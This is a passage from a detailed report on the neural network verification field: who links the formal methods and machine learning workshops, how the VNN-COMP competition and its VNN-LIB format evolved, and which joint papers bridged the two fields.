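The other known speakers that year suggest that WFVML drew more on formal methods for its invited speakers than for its organising team. Kwiatkowska works in formal methods, and a former chair of FoMLAS took part in the talk by Albarghouthi and Yuhao Zhang (not Huan Zhang). Gagandeep Singh probably spoke again, because he presented *Trust and Safety with Certified AI* (Singh, 2023) at ICML on the day the workshop met. The talk discussed how certified AI could give networks guarantees beyond a finite test set. At most five speakers are known, and they gave four talks. ICML advertised eight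 invited speakers, so the list is incomplete and the count for that year excludes all five.

At least nine people organised, spoke at or served on a committee for SAIV or an earlier meeting at a formal methods conference, and also organised or spoke at WFVML. The earlier meetings counted here are FoMLAS, VNN in 2020, and Security and Reliability of Machine Learning (SRML), a workshop held online in October 2021 alongside ATVA, a conference on automated verification and analysis.

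| Person | Main field | At a formal methods conference | At WFVML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aws Albarghouthi | programming languages | chair, FoMLAS 2020 and 2021 | speaker, 2023 |
| Suman Jana | security | programme committee, FoMLAS 2019 | speaker, 2022 |
| Changliu Liu | robotics | organiser, VNN 2020 | speaker, 2022 |
| Armando Solar-Lezama | programming languages | keynote speaker, SAIV 2026 | speaker, 2023 |
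| Zico Kolter | machine learning | keynote speaker, SRML 2021 | organiser, 2022 and 2023 |
| Huan Zhang | machine learning | sent the invitation, SRML 2021 | organiser, 2022 and 2023 |
| Cho-Jui Hsieh | machine learning | panellist, SRML 2021 | organiser, 2022 and 2023 |
| Wan-Yi Lin | machine learning | panellist, SRML 2021 | organiser, 2022 |
| Aditi Raghunathan | machine learning | speaker and panellist, SRML 2021 | organiser, 2022 |

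More than half of the list depends on SRML, a one-day online workshop. Zhang (2021), in *ATVA 2021 Workshop on Security and Reliability of Machine Learning*, announced two keynotes, ten invited talks and two panels, and described ATVA to readers as a well-recognised conference. But SRML looks more like a machine learning workshop hosted by a formal methods conference than a mixed meeting. ATVA (2021) listed six people for the first panel: Matthias Hein, Hsieh, Johnson, Lin, Raghunathan and Florian Tramèr. None of them worked mainly in formal methods, though Johnson worked in control, a nearby field. Nine months later, five of the people involved in SRML were organising WFVML at ICML.

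If SRML is excluded, four people remain, all from a third field. They moved between the two sides more easily than people whose careers were in either one, perhaps because neither CAV nor ICML was their main conference.

Barrett is not in the table because his known role at the formal methods meetings was as an author. He is still the clearest case of someone from formal methods taking on work at a machine learning conference. He organised WFVML in 2022 and co-authored papers there and at FoMLAS that summer. EasyChair's FoMLAS list includes two of these papers, one on simplifying convolutional networks and one on verifiers that produce proofs.

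Guy Katz, who wrote both of those papers with him, stayed on the formal methods side. He chaired FoMLAS three times, co-edited its 2022 volume with Isac and colleagues, and was a chair of SAIV in 2024. He was not an organiser of either WFVML, or a speaker or author at the first. His keynote speaker biography for CAV 2026 describes his research as bridging the gap between formal methods and software engineering.

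Zhang's record is nearly the reverse of Katz's. He organised both editions of WFVML but was not a chair or known invited speaker at SAIV. But Katz was on the committee of the 2019 VNN symposium where Zhang's RecurJac paper appeared, and both later used VNN's mailing list to advertise their own meetings. Vechev was also on the 2019 committee and later organised both editions of WFVML, but he is not among SAIV's chairs or known invited speakers either.

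### Authors at both kinds of workshop

Authors choose where to submit, so their names are better evidence of interest than an organiser's invitations. The WFVML 2022 programme on ICML's site lists 23 papers by 88 different authors. It gives two author lists for the paper on computer systems benchmarks, and this count uses the longer one.

At least three of the 88 WFVML authors also had work at FoMLAS that summer: Barrett, Alessio Lomuscio and Corina Păsăreanu. Including SAIV in 2024 adds Haoze Wu, who co-wrote the paper on quantised networks there with Barrett. These four make up about 5% of the WFVML authors. Barrett, Păsăreanu and Wu co-wrote one WFVML paper, on certified robustness against real-world distribution shifts, so the overlap comes from only two of the 23 papers.

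Two others worked on both sides but are not known to have published at both. Johnson co-wrote two WFVML papers in 2022, one on repairing unsafe networks and one on neural ordinary differential equations, in which a network describes how a state changes continuously over time. He organised VNN at CAV in 2020 and was a chair of SAIV in 2024. Stanley Bak, who co-wrote the ACAS Xu paper, helped run VNN-COMP.

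Few people are known to have returned to WFVML with a second paper. ICML's list of afternoon posters for 2023 has 36 authors, not counting the placeholder John Doe. Four of them were also authors in 2022: Rudy Bunel, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Kumar and Liu. Bunel, Dvijotham and Kumar wrote together in both years, and none of the four came mainly from formal methods. Some of the 2022 authors from formal methods may have been in the 2023 morning session, which the list does not cover.

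Caterina Urban, who works on formal methods for machine learning, described the same separation in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning*. She said that much of the formal methods community's research on the subject had progressed with "minimal dialogue and collaboration with the ML community", which often underappreciates it. She was advocating closer contact, which gave her a reason to stress the gap, but the rosters are consistent with her account.

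### Did organisers choose for balance?

Lists of organisers and speakers might make a workshop look more mixed than its audience was. WFVML's organisers had a reason to aim for variety because they had to describe their plans to ICML. In 2022 they advertised speakers with "diverse research and demographic backgrounds", and in 2023 they advertised a diverse team from several institutions.

If they were selecting for balance between formal methods and machine learning, they did not achieve it. The variety came from the third class. Such selection would also mean that the true mix was lower than one in 25, which would strengthen the finding that few formal methods researchers took part.

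The papers point the other way. At least four of the 23 at WFVML 2022 had an author from formal methods:

- Lomuscio's paper on parametric ReLUs
- Barrett, Păsăreanu and Wu's paper on distribution shifts
- a paper by Philipp Kern, Marko Kleine Büning and Carsten Sinz on tighter interval bounds
- a paper by Serge Durand and Augustin Lemesle on choosing which inputs to split

The four papers make up 17% of the 23, compared with one in 15 (7%) for that year's organisers and speakers. Counting research on hybrid systems as formal methods would add Johnson's two papers and Bak's, bringing the total to seven, or 30%. (A hybrid system combines continuous change with discrete switching, like a thermostat and the room it heats.) A paper can have authors from several fields, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, formal methods researchers seem to have been more willing to submit to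 WFVML than their share of its organising team would suggest.

The audience could have differed from both groups. Anyone registered for ICML's workshops could probably walk in, so machine learning researchers with no previous interest in verification may have heard a talk or two, which the programme would not record. But some of the most likely attendees may have been at the adversarial machine learning workshop held the same day, whose organisers included Eric Wong, Kolter's co-author on provable defenses.

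There were also fewer independent groups than people. Zhang was Kolter's postdoctoral researcher when they organised the first WFVML. The 2023 organisers included Anderson and Sojoudi, who had presented a joint paper the year before, and Vechev and Mark Müller, both of ETH Zurich.

### What happens to the third class

People from other fields filled 17 of the 47 places, more than people from formal methods did. If the places are divided into only two sides, the result depends on which side these 17 are assigned to.

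| Treatment of other fields | Formal methods share at WFVML | Machine learning share at SAIV |
|---|---|---|
| Kept separate | 1 of 25 (4%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Counted as formal methods | 11 of 25 (44%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Counted as machine learning | 1 of 25 (4%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |

Counting control theorists as formal methods researchers makes the ICML series look almost evenly split between the two fields, but leaves the CAV series as one-sided as before. Counting them as machine learning researchers does the reverse. An organiser of either series could therefore choose the definition that makes their own meeting look balanced.

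Merging only programming languages into formal methods is easier to defend, because researchers in both fields prove things about programs and many publish in both. This merger raises the formal methods share at WFVML from one to five of 25 places, or 20%. Vechev accounts for two of the four added places because he organised both editions. The machine learning share at SAIV stays at three of 22.

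Control researchers are harder to assign to either side. Johnson, for example, brought methods and people from a third field. In slides from a 2024 talk, he wrote that he came from the hybrid systems and control community and had been developing formal verification methods for AI since about 2016. That community has its own conference and its own verification competition, ARCH-COMP. According to MEMOCODE's *Keynote Speakers* (2024), Johnson helped to organise ARCH-COMP's category for neural network control systems, as well as VNN-COMP and SAIV.

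By 2024, WFVML's organisers no longer thought in terms of two groups. They described a gap between formal verification and machine learning in their unconfirmed proposal for NeurIPS, but for WFVML they promised invited speakers from machine learning, formal methods, programming languages and security.

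## Shared file formats and competition rules

Few people had a role at both kinds of workshop, but VNN-COMP has run tools from both traditions on the same problems every year since 2020. To compare them, its organisers had to choose formats for networks and properties and decide what to accept as an answer.

### Seven competitions

*VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation* (Johnson, 2020) announced the first competition as part of that year's VNN workshop. The competition would have no rankings because the field was so young, and its main purpose was to share and standardise benchmarks. Eight teams ran their tools on their own computers. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), these had from 4 to 40 CPUs and from 16 to 756 GB of memory, so the results were not comparable. SAIL (2020), a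 group at Imperial College London, still reported that both of its tools were among the best on several benchmarks.

Rankings began in 2021.

| Year | Host | Teams | Benchmarks | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | VNN, online | 8 | 5 | no ranking |
| 2021 | FoMLAS, online | 12 | 8, plus 1 unscored | α,β-CROWN |
| 2022 | FoMLAS, Haifa | 11 | 12, plus 1 unscored | α,β-CROWN |
| 2023 | FoMLAS, Paris | – | – | – |
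| 2024 | SAIV, Montreal | 8 | 20 | α,β-CROWN |
| 2025 | SAIV, Zagreb | 8, of which 1 withdrew | 25 | α,β-CROWN |
| 2026 | SAIV, Lisbon | 11, with 13 tools | 30 | α,β-CROWN |

The 2024 counts come from *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). The runners-up were VeriNet in 2021, MN-BaB in 2022, NeuralSAT in 2025 and Vibecheck in 2026. In 2026, α,β-CROWN narrowly beat Vibecheck on the main set of benchmarks, scoring 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400 to Vibecheck's 2,278.6. PyRAT scored 1,813.6.

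All the teams used only CPUs in 2020. By 2022 the top three teams used machines with graphics processors, which compute linear bounds quickly, and in 2026 ten of the 13 tools ran on such machines. However, PyRAT's developers guarantee protection against rounding error only on CPUs, and they moved from a CPU machine in 2025 to one with a graphics processor in 2026. Brix and colleagues had already judged that few or none of the tools were safe against rounding error.

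### How the organisers run an entry

A benchmark is a set of related *instances*, each with a network in an ONNX file, a property in a VNN-LIB file and a time limit. The benchmark's proposer sets the time limits, which should total no more than six hours, although those of two 2026 benchmarks totaled 11.5 and 15 hours. The ACAS Xu networks from the Reluplex tests are used in 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds.

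Each team picks one of several rented Amazon machines, most of which cost about three dollars an hour in 2022, and submits scripts that the organisers use to install and run its tool. The organisers also time each tool on trivial networks and adjust the time limits so that startup time does not count against it. Teams may tune their tools to each benchmark but must fix the settings before the final test instances become public (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023).

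A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score on average only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organisers rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080. A single wrong answer on the smaller benchmark cancels all the points a tool could have earned there.

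In 2026, a late bug in a new tool called Agate corrupted its counterexamples and caused 955 wrong answers. Its final score was zero, so a benchmark score apparently cannot go negative.

| Rule | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes between tools | majority vote | a valid counterexample decides | the same, with a stricter check |
| Wrong answer | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| Violation that a simple attack finds | 1 point | 10 points | 10 points |
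| Bonus for speed | up to 2 points | yes | none since 2025 |
| Choice of benchmarks | each team could propose one | each team could submit or endorse two | teams vote |
| Installing the tools | organisers, by hand | automatic | automatic |

One tool with a genuine counterexample could lose the vote to two that had missed it. In 2021, third place depended on which voting scheme the organisers used. In the 2026 vote on benchmarks, a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants want it, and otherwise goes into an extended track with its own ranking.

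Teams can argue about the rules on GitHub each spring, but the organisers' reports are the clearest record of who wanted which changes. In 2023, Brix and colleagues proposed tracking progress from year to year, restricting tuning, giving tools many properties at once and testing more rigorously for false proofs. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still listed all four as ideas for the future. They had made a more practical change by publishing the evaluation software, so that teams could test on their own computers without spending the competition's money.

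### Why the good answer is "unsat"

The property from the first section, that y is at most 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1, comes down to three assertions in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (> Y_0 1.5))
```

X_0 is the network's first input and Y_0 its first output. The operator comes before its arguments, as in SMT-LIB, the format that SMT solvers use.

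The third line is the negation of the property, as in Reluplex's queries, so that the verifier can search for a violation. Brix and colleagues took this convention from SAT solving, the search for values that make a logical formula true. If the verifier returns *sat*, some input satisfies all three assertions and is a counterexample to the property. If it returns *unsat*, no such input exists and the property holds. The correct result here is *unsat*, but with 0.8 in place of 1.5 it would be *sat*, and X_0 = 0.9 would be a counterexample.

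An image classifier with ten labels violates robustness if any of the nine wrong labels scores at least as high as the correct one, so the query must join nine conditions with "or".

### Counterexamples on the borderline

The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, but Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that rounding could make the same input violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two rankings, one requiring an exact violation and the other allowing an error of 10⁻⁶. Between the two, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, and the number of wrong answers from a tool called SobolBox rose from 55 to 437.

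A tolerance can cause a correct proof to be scored as wrong. The property y ≤ 1 holds for the small network, and the input x = 1 gives y = 1, which does not violate it. But if the check accepts any output above 1 − 10⁻⁶ as a violation, x = 1 counts as a counterexample, and every tool that proved the property loses 150 points.

Kaulen and colleagues called for a discussion, and the 2026 rule followed. The input must now satisfy its constraints exactly. The output, which the organisers compute with one fixed version of the ONNX software, may violate its constraints by up to 10⁻⁴. A tool with such a near miss gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against tools that reported unsat. In the example, both sides would score 10 even though they contradict each other. This is fairer than penalising a correct proof, but it does not settle which side was right.

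### Answers that nobody checks

A tool that answers sat must supply an input as a counterexample, but the organisers accept an unsat answer without evidence unless another tool produces a counterexample. A tool can therefore get credit for unsat answers it has not proved. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and answers unsat if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025, under the exact check, the organisers credited SobolBox with 1,122 unsat answers on the regular track, compared with 1,074 for PyRAT, which computes bounds that cover every input.

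Two benchmarks have known answers. Edoardo Manino built one from 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable. The network's inputs range from 0 to 1 and stand for truth values. One output reaches 1 if the formula is true, and the other is positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The verifier must determine whether the first output can be at least 1 while the second is at most 0, which is possible only when the formula is satisfiable. The α,β-CROWN team contributed the other benchmark, SoundnessBench, which has counterexamples planted where the usual attacks tend to miss them.

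In late 2026, the organisers were still only planning to treat known answers as the ground truth, so a false unsat result could go unpenalised even when the correct answer was known. In the longer term, they aim to require a proof that another program can check.

### Where VNN-LIB came from

The 2019 Stanford symposium closed with a discussion of benchmark formats, and VNN20 put VNN-LIB on the agenda for its live session in July 2020. *DNNV* (2021), by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, describes a program that translates a network and a property into each verifier's own input format, because the verifiers had no common one. It mentions two attempts to create a common format, VNN-LIB and SOCRATES. SOCRATES put the network and the property in the same file, while VNN-LIB kept them apart so that a user could check one property on many networks, or many properties on one network, without storing copies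 of either.

VNN-COMP began requiring the ONNX and VNN-LIB formats in 2021. VNN-LIB's creators, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues at the universities of Genoa and Sassari, did not describe it in a workshop paper until 2023, when they presented *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* at FoMLAS in Paris. Two of them, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, had published on verifying neural networks at CAV in 2010, seven years before Reluplex. The team modeled VNN-LIB on the shared problem libraries that had helped theorem proving and SAT solving advance, and noted that VNN-COMP was already using a preliminary version of the format.

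CoCoNet, which the paper also presents, is a graphical program for people who do not want to learn the format. The user builds a network from blocks or imports one from PyTorch, a common machine learning framework, then attaches a property through a form and saves both files.

The paper also shows how loosely the format was defined. It describes a file that lists the *safe* outputs, whereas VNN-COMP requires the unsafe ones, so the same file could have opposite meanings. In its example of a car's cruise control, the safe acceleration is between −3 and 1 in the formula but between −1 and 3 in the text.

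The paper is also unclear about how to number inputs. It allows an author to number the pixels of an image in a single sequence in row-major order (row by row), but its formula goes column by column. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the pixel in row 2 and column 3, counting from zero, should be number 2 × 28 + 3 = 59, but the formula gives 2 + 28 × 3 = 86. A programmer who followed the formula would verify the image with its rows and columns swapped.

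In practice, the competition's code served as a reference for the format. The documentation of *vnnlib*, a Python package for reading the format, uses the example parser that Stanley Bak wrote for VNN-COMP as its reference.

### Criticism from inside

The fullest critique came from people who used the format. Four of the eleven authors of Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, later helped to write the 2026 competition report, and another, Guy Katz, had chaired FoMLAS and SAIV. They had several complaints:

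- A query could refer to only one network, and not to the neurons inside it.
- Authors had to negate the property by hand.
- Files were very long. Robustness for an image with 792 inputs takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.
- Neither the format nor ONNX had a formal definition. ONNX's documentation explained convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence.
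- A query could not refer to a data set, although robustness is usually a claim about every image in one.

Verification researchers state a property in VNN-LIB, their shared standard, but machine learning researchers who train a network to satisfy the property write it in ordinary code as part of the training objective. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees that the two versions match, and they cite mismatches even for simple robustness. They would prefer a single language from which software generates both.

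They point to two languages that come closer, CAISAR and Vehicle. CAISAR, from the French research agency CEA, can send one specification to many verifiers and refer directly to data sets. Vehicle can also check that the dimensions in a specification match before any verifier runs, and can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the larger system, but it works with far fewer tools.

### Version 2.0

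One of the critics, Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia, responded by leading the work on a second version. He announced it on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind the new version. One of the paper's co-authors, Andrea Gimelli of Genoa, had worked on CoCoNet's interface as a master's student, so the new version kept a link with the original group.

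| Complaint in 2025 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| One network, no hidden neurons | several networks, several inputs and outputs, hidden layers |
| Negation by hand | unchanged |
| Long files | little changed, since each assertion still names single entries |
| No formal definition of the format | grammar, types and meaning, all checked in the proof assistant Agda |
| No formal definition of ONNX | left open, but kept separate |
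| No link to data sets | none |

Roy and colleagues therefore answered about half of the critique. They expect people to write specifications in a language like Vehicle or CAISAR and let it produce the VNN-LIB file, and the rest of the critique matters less if people do this.

The gain is easiest to see with two networks. The SAIV section compared a network f, with weights of 0.9, to its rounded version g, with weights of 1, and found that they differ by at most 0.1. After a line giving the version number, the new query would be:

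```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.1)
            (> (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.1)))
```

Under version 1.0, the author would have had to merge f and g into one ONNX file, and the verifier would have checked a network that nobody deploys. The "isomorphic-to" line declares that the two networks have the same structure but different weights, so the verifier can reuse results from one when analysing the other.

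The word "real" removes another old ambiguity. Most verifiers calculate as if networks used exact real numbers, although deployed networks round. An author who writes "real" explicitly allows this and accepts that rounding may make the result wrong, while one who writes "float32" is asking about the 32-bit arithmetic that the network actually uses.

ONNX was the harder problem, because it has no formal meaning and changes with every release. Roy and colleagues therefore define what any network format must supply: its number types, its arrays of numbers, a way to name a value inside the network, and the function that each network computes. They define the meaning of a query in terms of those parts, so when ONNX changes, someone has to update the parts but not VNN-LIB.

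Version 2.0 was adopted quickly, but most queries could still be expressed in version 1.0. All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came in both versions. The four benchmarks available only in version 2.0 were in the extended track and made up 200 of the 3,618 instances. Ladner and colleagues hope to drop the old version in 2027.

Roy and colleagues describe the response as overwhelmingly positive and thank 16 people for their advice. None of them was on the 2026 team of α,β-CROWN, the most successful verification tool to come out of machine learning.

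### Use outside the competition

Software that reads or writes VNN-LIB is easy to find. CAISAR has written VNN-LIB files for nnenum and α,β-CROWN since June 2023. VNN-LIB's current Python package can convert new queries into the form used in earlier competitions, and a VNN-LIB database records what each verifier supports by querying the verifier itself. But most of this software comes from groups that also enter or organise VNN-COMP. For example, CEA develops both CAISAR and PyRAT. The Genoa group used its own verifier in the 2024 competition, according to NeVerTools' *Command-line interface*.

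*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), a paper on traffic sign recognition, describes VNN-LIB as widely used, though it incorrectly expands the name as "Verified Neural Network Library". Traffic-sign networks were also a VNN-COMP benchmark from 2023, so the paper is only weak evidence that the format is used outside the competition.

It is less clear whether papers at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR regularly use VNN-COMP's benchmarks, and nobody appears to have published a count. There is better evidence that verification tools and benchmarks draw on work from these conferences. NNV now includes a statistical method from a NeurIPS 2025 paper, and Konstantin Kaulen built a 2026 benchmark from six networks trained with a method from ICLR 2024.

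Kaulen's benchmark also shows why machine learning researchers might want the competition, since which network looks better may depend on the verifier. They rank training methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. On one task, it certified 66.04% of images for an ordinary network and 60.28% for a wider one, but ran out of time on 6.58% and 14.33%, respectively. If all the timed-out images were robust, the totals would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wider network would score higher.

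Until then, the competition had included little of this work. Brix and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most of the competition's networks had been trained without considering later verification.

Verification researchers adopted ONNX from machine learning and have since adopted more of that field's software. The Vanderbilt group, whose tool NNV runs in MATLAB, entered the 2026 competition with a version rebuilt around PyTorch, partly to make it easier for deep learning researchers to use. Two other newcomers that year, Agate and Bright, use JAX, another machine learning framework.

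Common formats can also discourage teams from competing. In 2022, teams registered 18 tools for the competition but entered only 11. Brix and colleagues suspected that the work of supporting the formats and so many kinds of benchmark had discouraged the teams behind the rest.

### How much the workshops contributed

The VNN-LIB standard can best be traced to the VNN meetings of 2019 and 2020, which put file formats on the agenda and launched the competition. Verifiers adopted VNN-LIB because the competition required it in 2021, and a tool that could not read the files could not score. *DNNV* had offered translation as an alternative to a common format, which might have been enough if nobody had needed to run a dozen tools on the same files.

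FoMLAS and SAIV mostly hosted what others had organised. VNN-COMP teams take part remotely, and Wooding (2026) told them in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that they did not need to attend the symposium. The rules are worked out on GitHub. The main critique of VNN-LIB appeared at a programming languages conference, and Daggitt released the new version by email in December, when no workshop was meeting, although he used the old VNN mailing list. The competition was also modelled on an outside contest, ARCH-COMP for hybrid systems, according to VNN-COMP's 2022 website.

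The workshops had more influence on the competition's benchmarks and tools. In 2022, Marco Casadio and colleagues reported at FoMLAS that they could not verify their language classifier. The next year they presented a tool there for generating such verification problems, and this work led to the safeNLP benchmark, which supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 regular instances in 2026. PyRAT chooses which inputs to split with a method that its developers presented at WFVML in 2022. A benchmark on camera movement grew out of research that includes a paper from WFVML 2023.

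## Joint papers and job moves

Co-authorship is stronger evidence of contact between the fields than a shared file format. Writing a paper together usually takes months of joint work, while two groups can share a format without speaking to each other. But nobody appears to have published a study of who writes with whom in neural network verification.

The nearest substitute is *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a February 2026 literature review by Newcomb and Ochoa. They searched four digital libraries, kept 46 of the 916 results, and counted those papers by venue, country, year and citations, but not by co-author. Only two of the 46 came from workshops. None of the four libraries is the main source for NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR papers, so the review probably missed much of the machine learning research. Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder (2025) limited *A Literature Review on Verification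 and Abstraction of Neural Networks* to the formal methods community.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines a similar divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, and suggests what a fuller study could measure. It builds a network of coauthors and drops everyone with only one paper, which leaves 4,564 authors, or 22% of the data set. It then measures homophily, the tendency of people to work with others from their own group.

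Homophily, here the tendency to co-author within one's own discipline, has to be compared with chance. In a field with 60 formal methods researchers and 40 machine learning researchers, 2,400 of the 4,950 possible pairs (48%) are mixed. If only 5% of the actual co-author pairs were mixed, the divide would be deep, and a rise in that share over time would suggest that something was closing it. To credit the workshops, a study would also have to compare attendees with similar people who did not attend.

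Until someone does this work, the evidence consists of individual cases. As in the first section, a joint paper must have at least one author from each field.

### The team behind α,β-CROWN

The VNN-COMP (2021) award certificate for α,β-CROWN lists nine people at four universities: Huan Zhang and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon; Cho-Jui Hsieh, Zhouxing Shi and Yihan Wang at UCLA; Kaidi Xu and Xue Lin at Northeastern; and Suman Jana and Shiqi Wang at Columbia. None of them came mainly from formal methods. The two at Columbia worked in computer security and had published a verification method at a security conference in 2018. α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool in a competition held alongside CAV, was therefore built by machine learning and security researchers.

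This partnership began before WFVML and helped to create it. Four of the nine organised the workshop in 2022, and Jana gave an invited talk.

Zhang's publications are a good place to check whether organising a workshop together leads to joint papers, because he organised both editions and had 65 conference papers by mid-2025. He had already written with four of his eight fellow organisers from 2022: Hsieh, Kolter, Xu and Leslie Rice. His dblp page, *Huan Zhang 0001*, lists no paper between the workshop and mid-2025 with any of the other four, Clark Barrett, Wan-Yi Lin, Aditi Raghunathan and Martin Vechev. Nor does it list one with Brendon Anderson, Mark Müller, Somayeh Sojoudi or Shubham Ugare, who became organisers in 2023. This is only one person's record.

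The team's base later moved with Zhang to the University of Illinois. The team's GitHub page, Verified Intelligence, describes a group led from there, with members at four other universities. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and three colleagues, all at Illinois, presents a more recent addition to the tool.

### From an ICML workshop to TACAS

One paper from this team did reach a formal methods conference. Shi, Jin and colleagues presented a poster, *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound* (2023), at the second WFVML. The same six people posted a longer version, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), and published it at TACAS in 2025.

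Their method, GenBaB, extends branch and bound beyond ReLU networks. Splitting a ReLU at 0 leaves two straight pieces, so the verifier doesn't need to split it anywhere else, but a sigmoid or a sine stays curved wherever the verifier splits it. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also multiply internal values, and a product has two inputs that the verifier could split.

Suppose a network multiplies x by w = 1 − x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the property is that the product is at most 0.4. The true maximum is 1/4. The verifier needs linear upper bounds on xw, and it can get them by multiplying quantities that are never negative:

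- x(1 − w) ≥ 0, so xw ≤ x.
- (1 − x)w ≥ 0, so xw ≤ w.

The average of the two bounds is (x + w)/2, which is always 1/2 because x + w = 1. No other mixture of them does better, so the proof fails.

Splitting at 1/2 helps, while splitting at 0 would not, since x is never below 0. When x ≤ 1/2, the product (1/2 − x)w is never negative, so xw ≤ w/2. Adding one third of the bound x to two thirds of the bound w/2 gives (x + w)/3 = 1/3. A similar calculation gives the same bound when x ≥ 1/2. Since 1/3 is below 0.4, the property follows. The calculation keeps the old range for w because GenBaB saves time by updating only the range of the value it splits.

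The midpoint works here, but it is often a poor choice. For a sine whose input lies between −2 and 3, Shi and colleagues find that the best split is at 1.52, not at the midpoint of 0.5. They choose the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. The program computes these points in advance for many ranges and stores them in a table, where the verifier looks them up. Computing them takes between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per model.

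GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. Computing the final bound for every option would take too long, so it updates the linear bounds just after the candidate neuron, then goes directly to the network's inputs using bounds saved from its first pass. An earlier rule from Bunel and colleagues stopped before the candidate neuron and ignored the remaining linear terms, which made its estimates less accurate.

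The table gives the number of cases verified. "4 × 100" means four layers of 100 neurons each. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step, and a vision transformer applies the transformer design to images. The last row is a problem in running an electricity grid.

| Network | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 | 100 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 | 100 |
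| GeLU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 | 100 |
| LSTM, 4 steps, 32 neurons | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 72 | 92 |
| Power grid | 16 | 22 | 22 |

The upper limit excludes cases in which an attack found a counterexample. For the image networks, Shi and colleagues also removed the cases that ordinary CROWN could already prove, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often GenBaB would succeed on a random image. On the sine network, most of the gain came from choosing neurons better. A version of the older rule verified 9 cases, the new rule verified 56, and adding the stored splitting points brought the total to 60.

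The power grid problem was a benchmark in VNN-COMP 2023, and Shi and colleagues were the first to verify it. The problem does not appear in the workshop abstract. The competition therefore influenced the content of the paper.

But the paper does not meet the definition of a joint paper, because Jana came from security and the other five from machine learning. The TACAS version joined the two fields only by appearing at a formal methods conference. It is the only paper at such a conference in dblp's list of Zhang's work from 2019 to mid-2025.

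### Two papers that meet the definition

The clearest joint papers come from the developers of Marabou. In 2022 Haoze Wu, Barrett and Corina Păsăreanu, who all worked in formal methods, wrote the WFVML paper on real-world distribution shifts with Alexander Robey and Hamed Hassani, who worked mainly in machine learning, and four others. Each field supplies one part of the method. A generative model learns from data how images change in practice, and the verifier then checks the classifier against those changes. Generative models often use sigmoids, which the verifier handles by abstraction refinement, the loop of simplifying and restoring that CNN-Abs also used.

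Contact between the two fields can also consist of one group closely reading the other's results. Shi and colleagues, on the machine learning side, compared the paper's published results with their own on a nine-layer sigmoid network. The paper reported 96 of 100 images verified, but an attack had found counterexamples for 8 of the 100. If both groups used the same images, at least four of the 96 proofs were wrong.

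The second paper appeared in 2023 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. It gives bounds on softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Wu and Barrett wrote it with Dennis Wei, Pin-Yu Chen and two others. Chen had co-authored CROWN, and here he worked with Barrett, a co-author of Reluplex.

A paper can have many authors from different institutions without showing that formal methods and machine learning researchers work together. The critique of VNN-LIB by Cordeiro and colleagues has eleven authors, including Wu, Guy Katz, Taylor Johnson and Ekaterina Komendantskaya, but none came mainly from machine learning. It is good evidence that verification groups work with each other.

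### Competition reports and Christopher Brix

The reports on VNN-COMP have the most direct link to a meeting, because they would not exist without the competition. Christopher Brix, Müller, Stanley Bak, Johnson and Changliu Liu wrote the report reviewing its first three years. Müller counts as a machine learning researcher, Bak and Johnson work on hybrid systems, Liu works in robotics, and Brix is hard to classify. The report therefore meets the definition only if hybrid systems counts as formal methods or Brix counts as a formal methods researcher.

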